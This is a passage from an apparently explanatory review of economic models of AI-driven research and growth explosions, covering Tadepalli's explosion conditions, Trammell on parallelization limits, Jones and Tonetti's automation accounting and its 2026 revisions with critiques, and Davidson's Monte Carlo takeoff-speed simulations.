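Tadepalli tries to answer this question for AI research. He assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power to run AI. If R is research output, AI technology improves at the rate

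$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as much research to double the speed of progress.

Better technology helps research in two ways. It improves capability, reducing the human share of tasks according to the formula 1 − f = A^(−μ). It also improves efficiency, so that the same chips do more work on each task that AI can do. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η. Progress explodes if, and only if,

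$$\lambda\eta > 1-\varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{1-\sigma} > 1-\varphi$$

(Tadepalli writes 1 − φ as β.) The tasks that people still do hold research back if efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't. If only capability improves quickly, the same amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks, so the laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips for another 4,000 researchers' worth of work could never do more work than 5,000 researchers.

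Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for the same doubling of research. Both have to be above 1, so that each doubling of research produces more than enough improvement to produce the next doubling.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
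|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Suppose that AI can do half of the research tasks in the laboratory. If there is no duplication and σ is 0.61, as in Tadepalli's calibration, his central estimates imply this path:

| Doublings of total research | Tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Research output, compared with no AI |
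|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4,000 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | 80% | 8,400 | 8.8 times |
| 2 | 92% | 18,000 | 18 times |
| 3 | 97% | 37,000 | 38 times |

At first, research output rises faster than AI labour because AI is also taking over tasks that had been slowing the laboratory. After that, research output only roughly doubles at each step. By then AI can do nearly everything, so progress depends on how quickly efficiency improves.

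With efficiency returns at 1.07, the explosion builds slowly. In the long run, each doubling of total research takes about 5 percent less time than the one before. If one doubling takes a year and the rest follow this pattern, reaching the singularity takes about 21 years. With efficiency returns at 2.52, the top of the interval, reaching it from a one-year doubling takes about a year and a half, as long as capability keeps up. So we can't infer much about how sudden the explosion would be from whether the conditions hold.

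Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn from the ranges in published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37 percent, only the capability condition holds, so slow progress in efficiency prevents an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because returns to efficiency are lower than returns to capability in 80 percent of simulations.

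Efficiency returns are calculated by comparing two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff at leading AI laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. These rates are so close that a small error in either could reverse the conclusion.

He combines estimates of efficiency growth ranging from about 10 percent a year to more than threefold. The lowest comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues on how much past algorithmic progress would also help small models. Using only that estimate would put efficiency returns at about 0.1, while using only the highest, which comes from AI prices, would put them at 1.36. Measuring efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

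### From time horizons to task shares

There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates progress in AI capabilities from the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures this as a "time horizon". A 50 percent time horizon of four hours means AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

To convert horizons into task shares, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He weights tasks by the hours they take people. To estimate how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, he uses 96 of METR's test tasks, which people had completed under timed conditions.

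Among these tasks, 74 percent of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. Above that length, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length reduces the hours in longer tasks by the same fraction. His estimate of that fraction is 60 percent. Each time AI's horizon doubles, it therefore takes over 60 percent of the work still left to people:

| AI's time horizon | Automated share of work, using the fitted curve |
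|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26% |
| 8 hours | 70% |
| 16 hours | 88% |
| 32 hours | 95% |
| 64 hours | 98% |

Tadepalli's calculation uses only how fast the human share falls, not the levels in the table. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and excludes the part due to larger training runs. At that rate, software progress alone would let AI take over about 69 percent of the remaining human work each year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's figure of 1.7 percent for machines in US private business.

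There is little evidence for the Pareto curve. Only 15 tasks are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli instead fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work. With data on real work by software developers, the figure is about 73 percent. His simulations include this range and lower values of σ, and their median for capability returns is 2.01, well below his central estimate of 3.45.

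METR's tasks also differ from much real research. They have a clear scope and require little outside context, and a computer can usually score the result. AI that can finish a well-defined 16-hour programming task may still be unable to choose a research direction or manage a project that changes as results come in.

The condition also depends on tasks far longer than any in the data. If 1 percent of research tasks always required people, for example because a person had to approve certain decisions, progress couldn't explode. But with σ at 0.61, research output could still rise about 130,000-fold before reaching its ceiling, which in practice might be hard to tell apart from an explosion.

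### Fixed chips and scarce experiments

Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because he thinks an explosion could happen too quickly for chip production to contribute much. This makes his conditions stricter than those in Davidson and colleagues' model, where higher output can finance more research. But he also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes his conditions easier to meet.

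His own sources allow a rough test of how much this matters. Ho and Whitfill (2025) count computing for experiments as about two thirds of the input to AI research and human work as one third. Spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, faster than the workforce. Dividing efficiency progress by this higher rate lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, and the first condition fails.

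Tadepalli uses the higher rate as the upper end of his range for research input, so his simulations cover part of this problem. But he still assumes that AI labour can replace all of the input. If AI labour could replace only the human third while experimentation stayed fixed, efficiency returns would be about 0.27.

That is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. If experiments became cheaper at the same rate as AI labour, the returns would be 0.80 again. By this calculation, the true value is somewhere in between, and an explosion driven only by software looks less likely than in Tadepalli's central estimates.

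The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between research labour and experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58 is right, a shortage of experiments wouldn't prevent an explosion. If their lower estimate of about zero is right, even 0.27 is too high unless experiments also become cheaper.

Progress could still be very fast if efficiency returns stayed just below 1. If they were 0.80 and the number of chips grew at a steady rate, feedback from AI research would eventually make progress five times as fast as chip growth alone would, but the speed would then level off.

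### How many researchers can work at once?

An explosion in AI research would involve a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, who would all need useful work. Tadepalli's λ allows for some duplicated work but doesn't limit how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers still make progress 1,000 times as fast.

Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they have to think of improvements, install them and test them, and some steps can't start until others finish.

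He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the technology for dividing and combining researchers' work. If a laboratory can coordinate only 10,000 AI researchers but runs a million, the other 990,000 add nothing until coordination improves. Better tools can raise the limit, but developing them also takes research.

Once research is fully automated, growth depends on how fast coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the growing amount of research labour, the explosion happens as in earlier models. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research labour grows, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

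Trammell argues against the reply that a developer with enough chips could try every possible AI model at once and pick the best. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would take more space than light could cross in the age of the universe.

A better reply is that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell accepts this and expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He also says AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by better judging which ideas to pursue. Tadepalli's model counts such improvement only as higher efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven by research judgement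 far better than any human's.

Trammell's argument mainly makes forecasts based on past returns to research less certain, because researchers have barely studied how quickly coordination improves. He doesn't claim that coordination will prevent or even delay an explosion. The workforce in Tadepalli's data grew 2.4-fold a year, which is little evidence of what would happen if it grew a hundredfold. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find out when extra agents stop helping.

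### From an explosion in AI to an explosion in output

Tadepalli's conditions are about progress in AI research, and the wider economy might not grow nearly as fast. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that improves itself until it is infinitely good at cognitive tasks. If physical tasks are essential and get no easier, output still has a limit. In their model, output explodes only if the AI also finds ways to improve physical work without limit.

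They doubt that this will be possible for every task. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can become. If σ is below 1, output depends most on essential tasks that improve slowly, such as generating power, even when machines do all of those tasks.

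Partial automation could also weaken the incentive to do research. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which every innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that requires people. As machines complete the first step faster, new products replace old ones sooner, so companies earn less from each innovation and have less reason to pay for the human step. If innovations followed one another instantly, private returns to human research would fall to zero and growth would taper off. This result depends on companies recovering research costs from later profits, so public funding for the human step could weaken the effect.

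## What do the models predict when fitted to past automation?

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti predict that US growth will rise from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, growth in their model explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. They set the model's speed of automation by first measuring how much automation contributed to past growth.

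### Better machines or better workers?

Official statistics show how much US productivity grew, but not whether people or machines improved. Jones and Tonetti try to separate the two for private business and agriculture since 1950, and for four industries between 1987 and 2017.

They start with effective labour, which grew by 2.3 percent a year in private business. Part of that growth came from automation, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. The rest, which they call baseline growth, came from people getting better at their tasks and from general improvements such as higher quality. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, then

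$$\text{baseline growth} \le \text{growth of effective labour} - \frac{\theta}{1-\sigma}$$

If σ is 0.3 and θ (which Jones and Tonetti write as x) is 1.7 percent a year, the rate ChatGPT's estimates imply, automation accounts for about 2.4 percentage points of annual growth. That leaves baseline growth of at most −0.1 percent a year.

Total factor productivity (TFP) nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, so this growth must have come from machines improving faster than people. Faster machine improvement raises TFP only in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. Dividing TFP growth by this share, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed.

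The formula gives only a limit, because the tasks that firms automate may not be typical. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks have average or above-average labour costs, so automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks frees at least 1 percent of workers. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, and so spend a lot of labour on, tend to be easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing, for example, but not at complex mathematics.

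The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. If firms had mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, automation would explain less of past growth and machines' lead over people could be smaller.

A baseline close to zero is compatible with workers being much better educated than in 1950, because the official figures already remove the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

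| Sector | TFP growth per year | θ per year | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
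| Publishing, including software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

### If automation had stopped in 1950

The last column shows how much productivity growth the economy would have lost if machines had improved as fast as they did, but firms could have used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950 (or in 1987 for the four industries).

TFP in private business rose about 2.4-fold between 1950 and 2023. Without new automation, it would have risen by only about 12 percent, and its average annual growth would have been at least 87 percent lower.

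The loss is this large because capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent by 2023, so better machines would eventually have added almost nothing to productivity.

The losses are smaller in the four industries mainly because those losses had only thirty years to build up. Agriculture's loss is small because capital started with a large share of farm income, so that share had further to fall, and because machines' lead over people was the smallest of any sector.

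The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same speed even if nobody could use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti concede that research would probably have shifted. Inventors might, for example, have worked harder on helping people with the old tasks. The 87 percent is therefore better as a measure of how much past growth depended on automation than as an estimate of what the economy would have been like without it.

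The results for private business also depend heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen. This is hard to believe, and so is baseline growth of −0.9 percent a year, which would roughly halve baseline productivity over seven decades. Either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated how fast automation happened.

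Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The lead would then be only 0.1 points, and their formula would give a lower bound of only about 3 percent for the loss, so we could learn almost nothing from the 87 percent figure. In January they said they had also used Google's Gemini as a check, but a second language model may rely on the same incomplete historical sources.

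### How ideas and automation feed each other

The accounting takes past automation as given, whereas the forward model includes a mechanism that drives further automation. In that model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. As machines improve, they become cheaper to use than people for more tasks, so firms automate those tasks. Automation and better machines raise output, which funds more research.

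In the model, research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. The model has no separate share for research tasks, unlike Davidson's model, and it doesn't distinguish AI from other machines.

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of this loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\left(h + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,m\right)$$

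The first factor is the percentage increase in ideas that eventually follows from spending 1 percent more on research. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, it is one third. The bracket is the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas raises output per person. Here h is the effect of ideas on people's productivity, m is their effect on machines' productivity, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent. (Jones and Tonetti write h and m as θ with subscripts.)

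If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate.

### Two possible futures

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of inputs, both with a σ of 0.3. One matches private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
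|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial θ | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Close to infinite |

Growth in the private business case eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but it takes centuries to get close. (An income 13 percent above trend in 2060 implies that growth reaches 2.5 percent around then, somewhat earlier than the 2075 in the paper's introduction.)

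They don't publish the path of f, the share of tasks that machines do, but their starting values give a rough idea of it. If θ stayed at its initial value, f would rise from 81 percent in 2023 as follows:

| Year | f, private business | f, computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 86% | 90% |
| 2050 | 88% | 94% |
| 2060 | 90% | 96% |

The real paths are higher because automation speeds up in both simulations. In the computer industry case, growth of nearly 10 percent in 2040 implies that machines are taking over 6 to 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year by then. Even so, automating the last 19 percent of tasks takes nearly four decades.

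A formula in the paper's appendix approximates the time to infinite income as 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth). For the computer industry case, it gives 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation, so the approximation can be much too short.

The 2060 date also depends on when fast automation begins. The simulation starts in 2020, with incomes already growing at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual long-run rate. If the economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2030 instead, the simulation would reach infinite income around 2070.

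In both cases, Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. By default, people always have some tasks left, but their share shrinks towards zero. In one alternative, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes even with the private business inputs. In the other, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

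With the private business inputs, these three futures look almost the same for the next 75 years. For a long time, therefore, we couldn't tell from growth statistics whether the last few tasks were automatable.

### Why the results changed during 2026

Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper several times and warn that its numbers may change again. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a January talk, used a σ of 0.5. The paper's January version reported similar results:

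| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people, smallest in any sector | About 5 points | About 3 points |
| Machines' lead over people, private business | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Income in 2060, private business case | 19% above trend | 13% above trend |
| Φ, private business case | 1.40 | 0.95 |

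The lower σ explains the change in the historical results. The March version reproduces the January figures of 6.2 points and 134 percent when it resets σ to 0.5 as a sensitivity test. Jones and Tonetti found no new evidence that machines improved more slowly.

The revision also changed the long-run forecast. In the January version, growth exploded with the private business inputs, though the simple formula put infinite income 178 years away. In the March version, growth no longer exploded with those inputs. The March version also added the computer industry case, its only scenario in which AI changed the economy quickly.

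Growth in both cases is faster still in the slides for a talk Jones gave in May. In the fast case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth starts at 4.7 percent and later reaches 13 percent. According to the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak and read a later version of the paper, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 and σ is now 0.2. A lower σ would normally slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

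### Could σ be higher in the long run?

Firms can adapt more over decades than over a few years, so σ may be higher over the periods these simulations cover. But part of this adaptation is replacing people with machines on new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, that is automation, which raises f and not σ.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, because over time a company can also redesign a product to need less of a task that only people can do. A restaurant, for example, might switch to a menu that needs less skilled cooking. This substitution between tasks would raise σ itself.

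Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for relating Φ to historical data. The table shows what the shortcut implies for a higher σ in the private business case, with θ at 1.7 percent. The last column gives the time to infinite income, calculated with the simple formula.

| σ | Approximate Φ | Years to infinite income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | No explosion |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | No explosion |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | About 170 |
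| 0.61 (GATE) | 1.6 | About 80 |
| 2/3 (Davidson) | 1.9 | About 60 |

Even with Davidson's σ, a model fitted to past automation takes decades before growth explodes. The pace of automation seems to matter at least as much as σ in explaining Jones's slow growth, which Bayesian Investor attributes almost entirely to σ. With σ still at 0.3, the computer industry case reaches infinite income in about 40 years.

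### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Bayesian Investor's main objection is that AI has broken the historical trend. Each earlier machine did a narrow set of tasks, so people had to invent a new machine for each new kind of work. A general-purpose AI system can learn many kinds of work, including tasks that nobody designed it for. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

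The objection also applies to the fast case. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix of both. But in the fast case, machines start by taking over 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which was the computer industry's pace before today's AI. Matching the speed of the compute-based models would take about 52 percent a year. The computer industry is a useful example of fast automation, but there is no reason to think AI can't exceed its pace.

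Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because they expect robots to match a typical worker around 2030. The evidence for the 2030 date is thin, since it relies on recent demonstrations of robot dexterity and on the assumption that progress in cognitive tasks, such as the growth in METR's time horizons, will carry over to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would also give growth of at least 30 percent if it used faster automation, so the dispute is mostly about how fast automation will happen.

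The pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't depend on any measure of AI progress, so even a tenfold increase in AI capability would change nothing in the model unless somebody adjusted its settings. Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writing that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research before the rest of the economy changes.

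Coey also doubts that settings fitted to the past will stay the same. AI might make it easier to build on existing ideas, for instance by finding and combining earlier research, which would raise φ. In the private business case, raising φ alone from −2 to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to 1.43. By the simple formula, income would then become infinite in about 120 years. A small improvement in research could therefore make growth explode eventually, but an explosion within a few decades would require much larger changes.

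Coey also points out that each new idea in the model improves machines by the same percentage on every task. In reality, companies would direct research towards a task that holds back the whole economy, because automating it would be very profitable. This omission is serious because the model's slow growth depends on the hardest tasks staying hard.

Machines might also help people with the tasks that remain. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines do each task, and ideas make people only 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose "via introspection". Coey suggests that people and AI could do the bottleneck tasks together. If ideas helped people twice as much, Φ in the private business case would rise to about 1.1.

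Coey's proposal to add a separate stock of digital workers would change less, because Jones and Tonetti already count AI as capital, which the economy can accumulate. Digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if their number could grow much faster than ordinary capital.

Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them. Most of his suggestions would make growth faster, so the private business case probably understates the effect of AI if AI is as general as he and Bayesian Investor expect.

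Jones accepts part of the criticism. In an interview that Stanford GSB (2026) published in June, he said that automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution but that this kind "feels a little different". In the May slides, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He defends a slow transition by arguing that even impressive technologies take a long time to spread. Self-driving cars, for example, completed a US government race across the desert in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

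Jones and Tonetti presented the January results in an online discussion hosted by Princeton in February. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future*, summarises their conclusion as explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political problems and existential risks from AI. The fast case that Jones and Tonetti added in March cuts the delay to less than 40 years. Jones warns that the dangers could arrive well before the economic benefits. In the abstract of his 2026 essay, he writes that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, since an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

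## Which assumptions change the interval most?

In Davidson's simulations, the length of takeoff depends most on how much training compute full automation requires, followed by the effective FLOP gap. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP shortens the median interval from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The shape of the curve that links compute to automation can matter just as much, although it isn't on his list of the most important settings.

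### Ten thousand simulated takeoffs

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. Each run used a new value for every setting, drawn from a range between "conservative" (slower takeoff) and "aggressive" (faster takeoff). For most settings, half of the draws fell on each side of his best guess. The training requirement for full automation instead came from his adjusted version of the Bio Anchors distribution.

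The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. Runs with a high training requirement also tend to have a wide gap, because the hardest tasks may need expensive kinds of training that the first 20 percent don't. These runs also tend to have slower growth in investment, because investment would start from a higher base.

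These correlations produce more very short and very long takeoffs, because several settings lengthen or shorten takeoff together. Davidson thinks he probably made them too strong. But no draw can fall outside the ranges he chose, which makes extreme results rarer.

After he rejected draws that made existing AI too capable, the runs gave these intervals from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, in years:

| Percentile | General economy | AI research | General economy, median requirement 10³¹ | AI research, median requirement 10³¹ |
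|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

("AI research" here covers both software and hardware.)

The distribution has a long tail of slow takeoffs. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page from the model's website, gives a mean of 5.1 years for the general economy, well above the median of 2.9. It also puts the median date for 20 percent automation in 2038 and for full automation in 2043. Those dates are five years apart, but subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median interval.

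The intervals in the table cover only the runs that reach full automation before 2100, about 89 percent of the total. The other 11 percent probably include many of the slowest takeoffs, which the table therefore omits. The median also varies between versions of the analysis. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, with full automation in 2045.

A three-year interval can still count as a "slow takeoff" under another common definition, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In Davidson's simulations, the probability of a slow takeoff in this sense is 74 percent.

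### Davidson's own estimate

Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to allow for what the model leaves out:

| Percentile | 3% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General economy (years) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| AI research (years) | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

Davidson's allowances for delays and for sudden jumps in AI ability shift the median in opposite directions, so it hardly changes, but they make both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely. He puts the chance of a large jump somewhere around the human range at about 6 percent, defining a large jump as more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace happening all at once.

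### The settings that matter most

To find out which settings matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranks the most important for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The training compute required for full automation
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy
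6. How strongly the remaining human tasks limit research
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by running AI for longer

A lower training requirement shortens takeoff partly by limiting the gap. If 10³¹ FLOP is enough for all tasks, the gap can be at most about 4 orders of magnitude, whereas a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP allows up to 9.

It also means that takeoff starts while the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's chips. Without help from AI, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes about three years to cross if that share can grow enough, but five years if it can't grow at all.

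The requirement affects the date of full automation much more than the interval. Lowering its median to 10³¹ FLOP brings the median date forward by almost ten years, from 2043 to 2034, but shortens the median interval by only 1.2 years.

The gap is how much effective compute has to grow. At the best-guess simulation's average growth rate of 0.8 OOMs a year, each additional OOM adds about 15 months.

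The parallel research penalty, like Tadepalli's λ, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, ten times as much effort makes progress only about three times as fast. A severe penalty therefore removes much of the acceleration that AI would otherwise cause during takeoff.

Returns to software research determine whether that acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and there is no penalty for working in parallel. If the first doubling of total research takes a year, the next one takes:

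| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research | Time for the next doubling of research |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months |
| 1.25 (Davidson's best guess) | 10 months |
| 2.5 (his estimate from image recognition) | 4 months |

The ranking is only a rough guide. Epoch AI describes the sensitivity analysis on the model's website as "superficial". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, points out that the effect of one setting can depend on the others. For example, the penalty for parallel research matters little if the gap is narrow enough for developers to cross just by buying more chips. The reviewer suggests averaging each setting's effect over many values of the others and testing pairs of settings together.

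### Why a longer takeoff can finish sooner

If the training requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but makes full automation happen earlier, because AI can automate 20 percent of tasks with less compute.

Suppose full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the largest training run so far used 10²⁸. Effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and by 1 OOM a year after that:

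| Gap (OOMs) | Compute for 20% of tasks (FLOP) | Years until 20% | Years from 20 to 100% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³⁴ | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 10³² | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 10³⁰ | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Widening the gap from the narrowest to the widest triples the length of takeoff but brings full automation four years sooner. In the Full Takeoff Model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

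Davidson's dates are less sensitive to the training requirement than those in Bio Anchors. When the requirement rises from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, the Bio Anchors date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to 2062, while Davidson's date for full automation moves only from 2044 to 2050. In his comparison, the gap between the compute needed for 20 percent of tasks and for 100 percent also widens, from 4 to 6 orders of magnitude, so the compute needed for 20 percent rises only tenfold.

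The trade-off holds only if everything else stays the same, but the real causes of a slow takeoff may change other parameters too. If the later tasks are hard to automate because they depend on people's judgement at every step, the same difficulty could make people a tighter bottleneck in AI research. If we widen the gap to 7 OOMs, lower σ for research from 2/3 to 0.44 and don't let developers make up for smaller training runs by running AI for longer, the model gives a longer takeoff and a later date for full automation.

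Davidson also uses the model to argue that takeoff would last decades only if full automation is extremely hard. Once AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, investment and help from AI would make training runs grow very quickly. He thinks developers would then reach any moderate training requirement within about ten years.

### Does automation finish or tail off?

Two automation curves with the same effective compute gap can give very different intervals. Suppose effective compute grows by a steady 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and the gap from 20 to 100 percent of tasks is 4 OOMs. If each OOM adds the same number of percentage points, AI can do 90 percent of tasks after seven years and 100 percent after eight.

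Now suppose instead that each OOM reduces the human share of tasks by the same fraction. To make the two cases comparable, choose that fraction so that AI again reaches 90 percent in year 7:

| Year | Equal points per OOM | Equal fraction of remaining tasks per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 4 | 60% | 76% |
| 7 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 93% |
| 15 | 100% | 99% |

On the second curve, getting from 90 to 99 percent takes almost eight years, longer than getting from 20 to 90 percent. AI never reaches 100 percent, so an interval that ends there has no defined length. We would have to choose another endpoint, such as 99 percent, and the length of the interval would depend heavily on that choice.

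Feedback from AI research can reverse the comparison. If automating a share f of tasks multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − f), as in the rough calculation for Davidson's best-guess scenario, the first curve reaches 90 percent after about 3.2 years and 100 percent almost immediately after that. The second reaches 90 percent after 2.4 years and 99 percent after 2.7, because AI can do more of the research early on.

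This calculation leaves out diminishing returns, so it overstates the speed of both curves. But it shows that a long tail of difficult tasks causes a long delay only if automating the tasks AI can already do doesn't speed up progress much.

No model has strong evidence for either shape. Epoch's researchers chose GATE's straight line for simplicity, and Tadepalli's version of the second shape relies on very few long tasks.

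Davidson's curve is close to a straight line. In the code of the Full Takeoff Model, AI becomes able to do half of all tasks a little before the middle of the gap between 20 and 100 percent. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the share of tasks AI can do rises by about 17 percentage points per OOM up to that point and about 22 after it.

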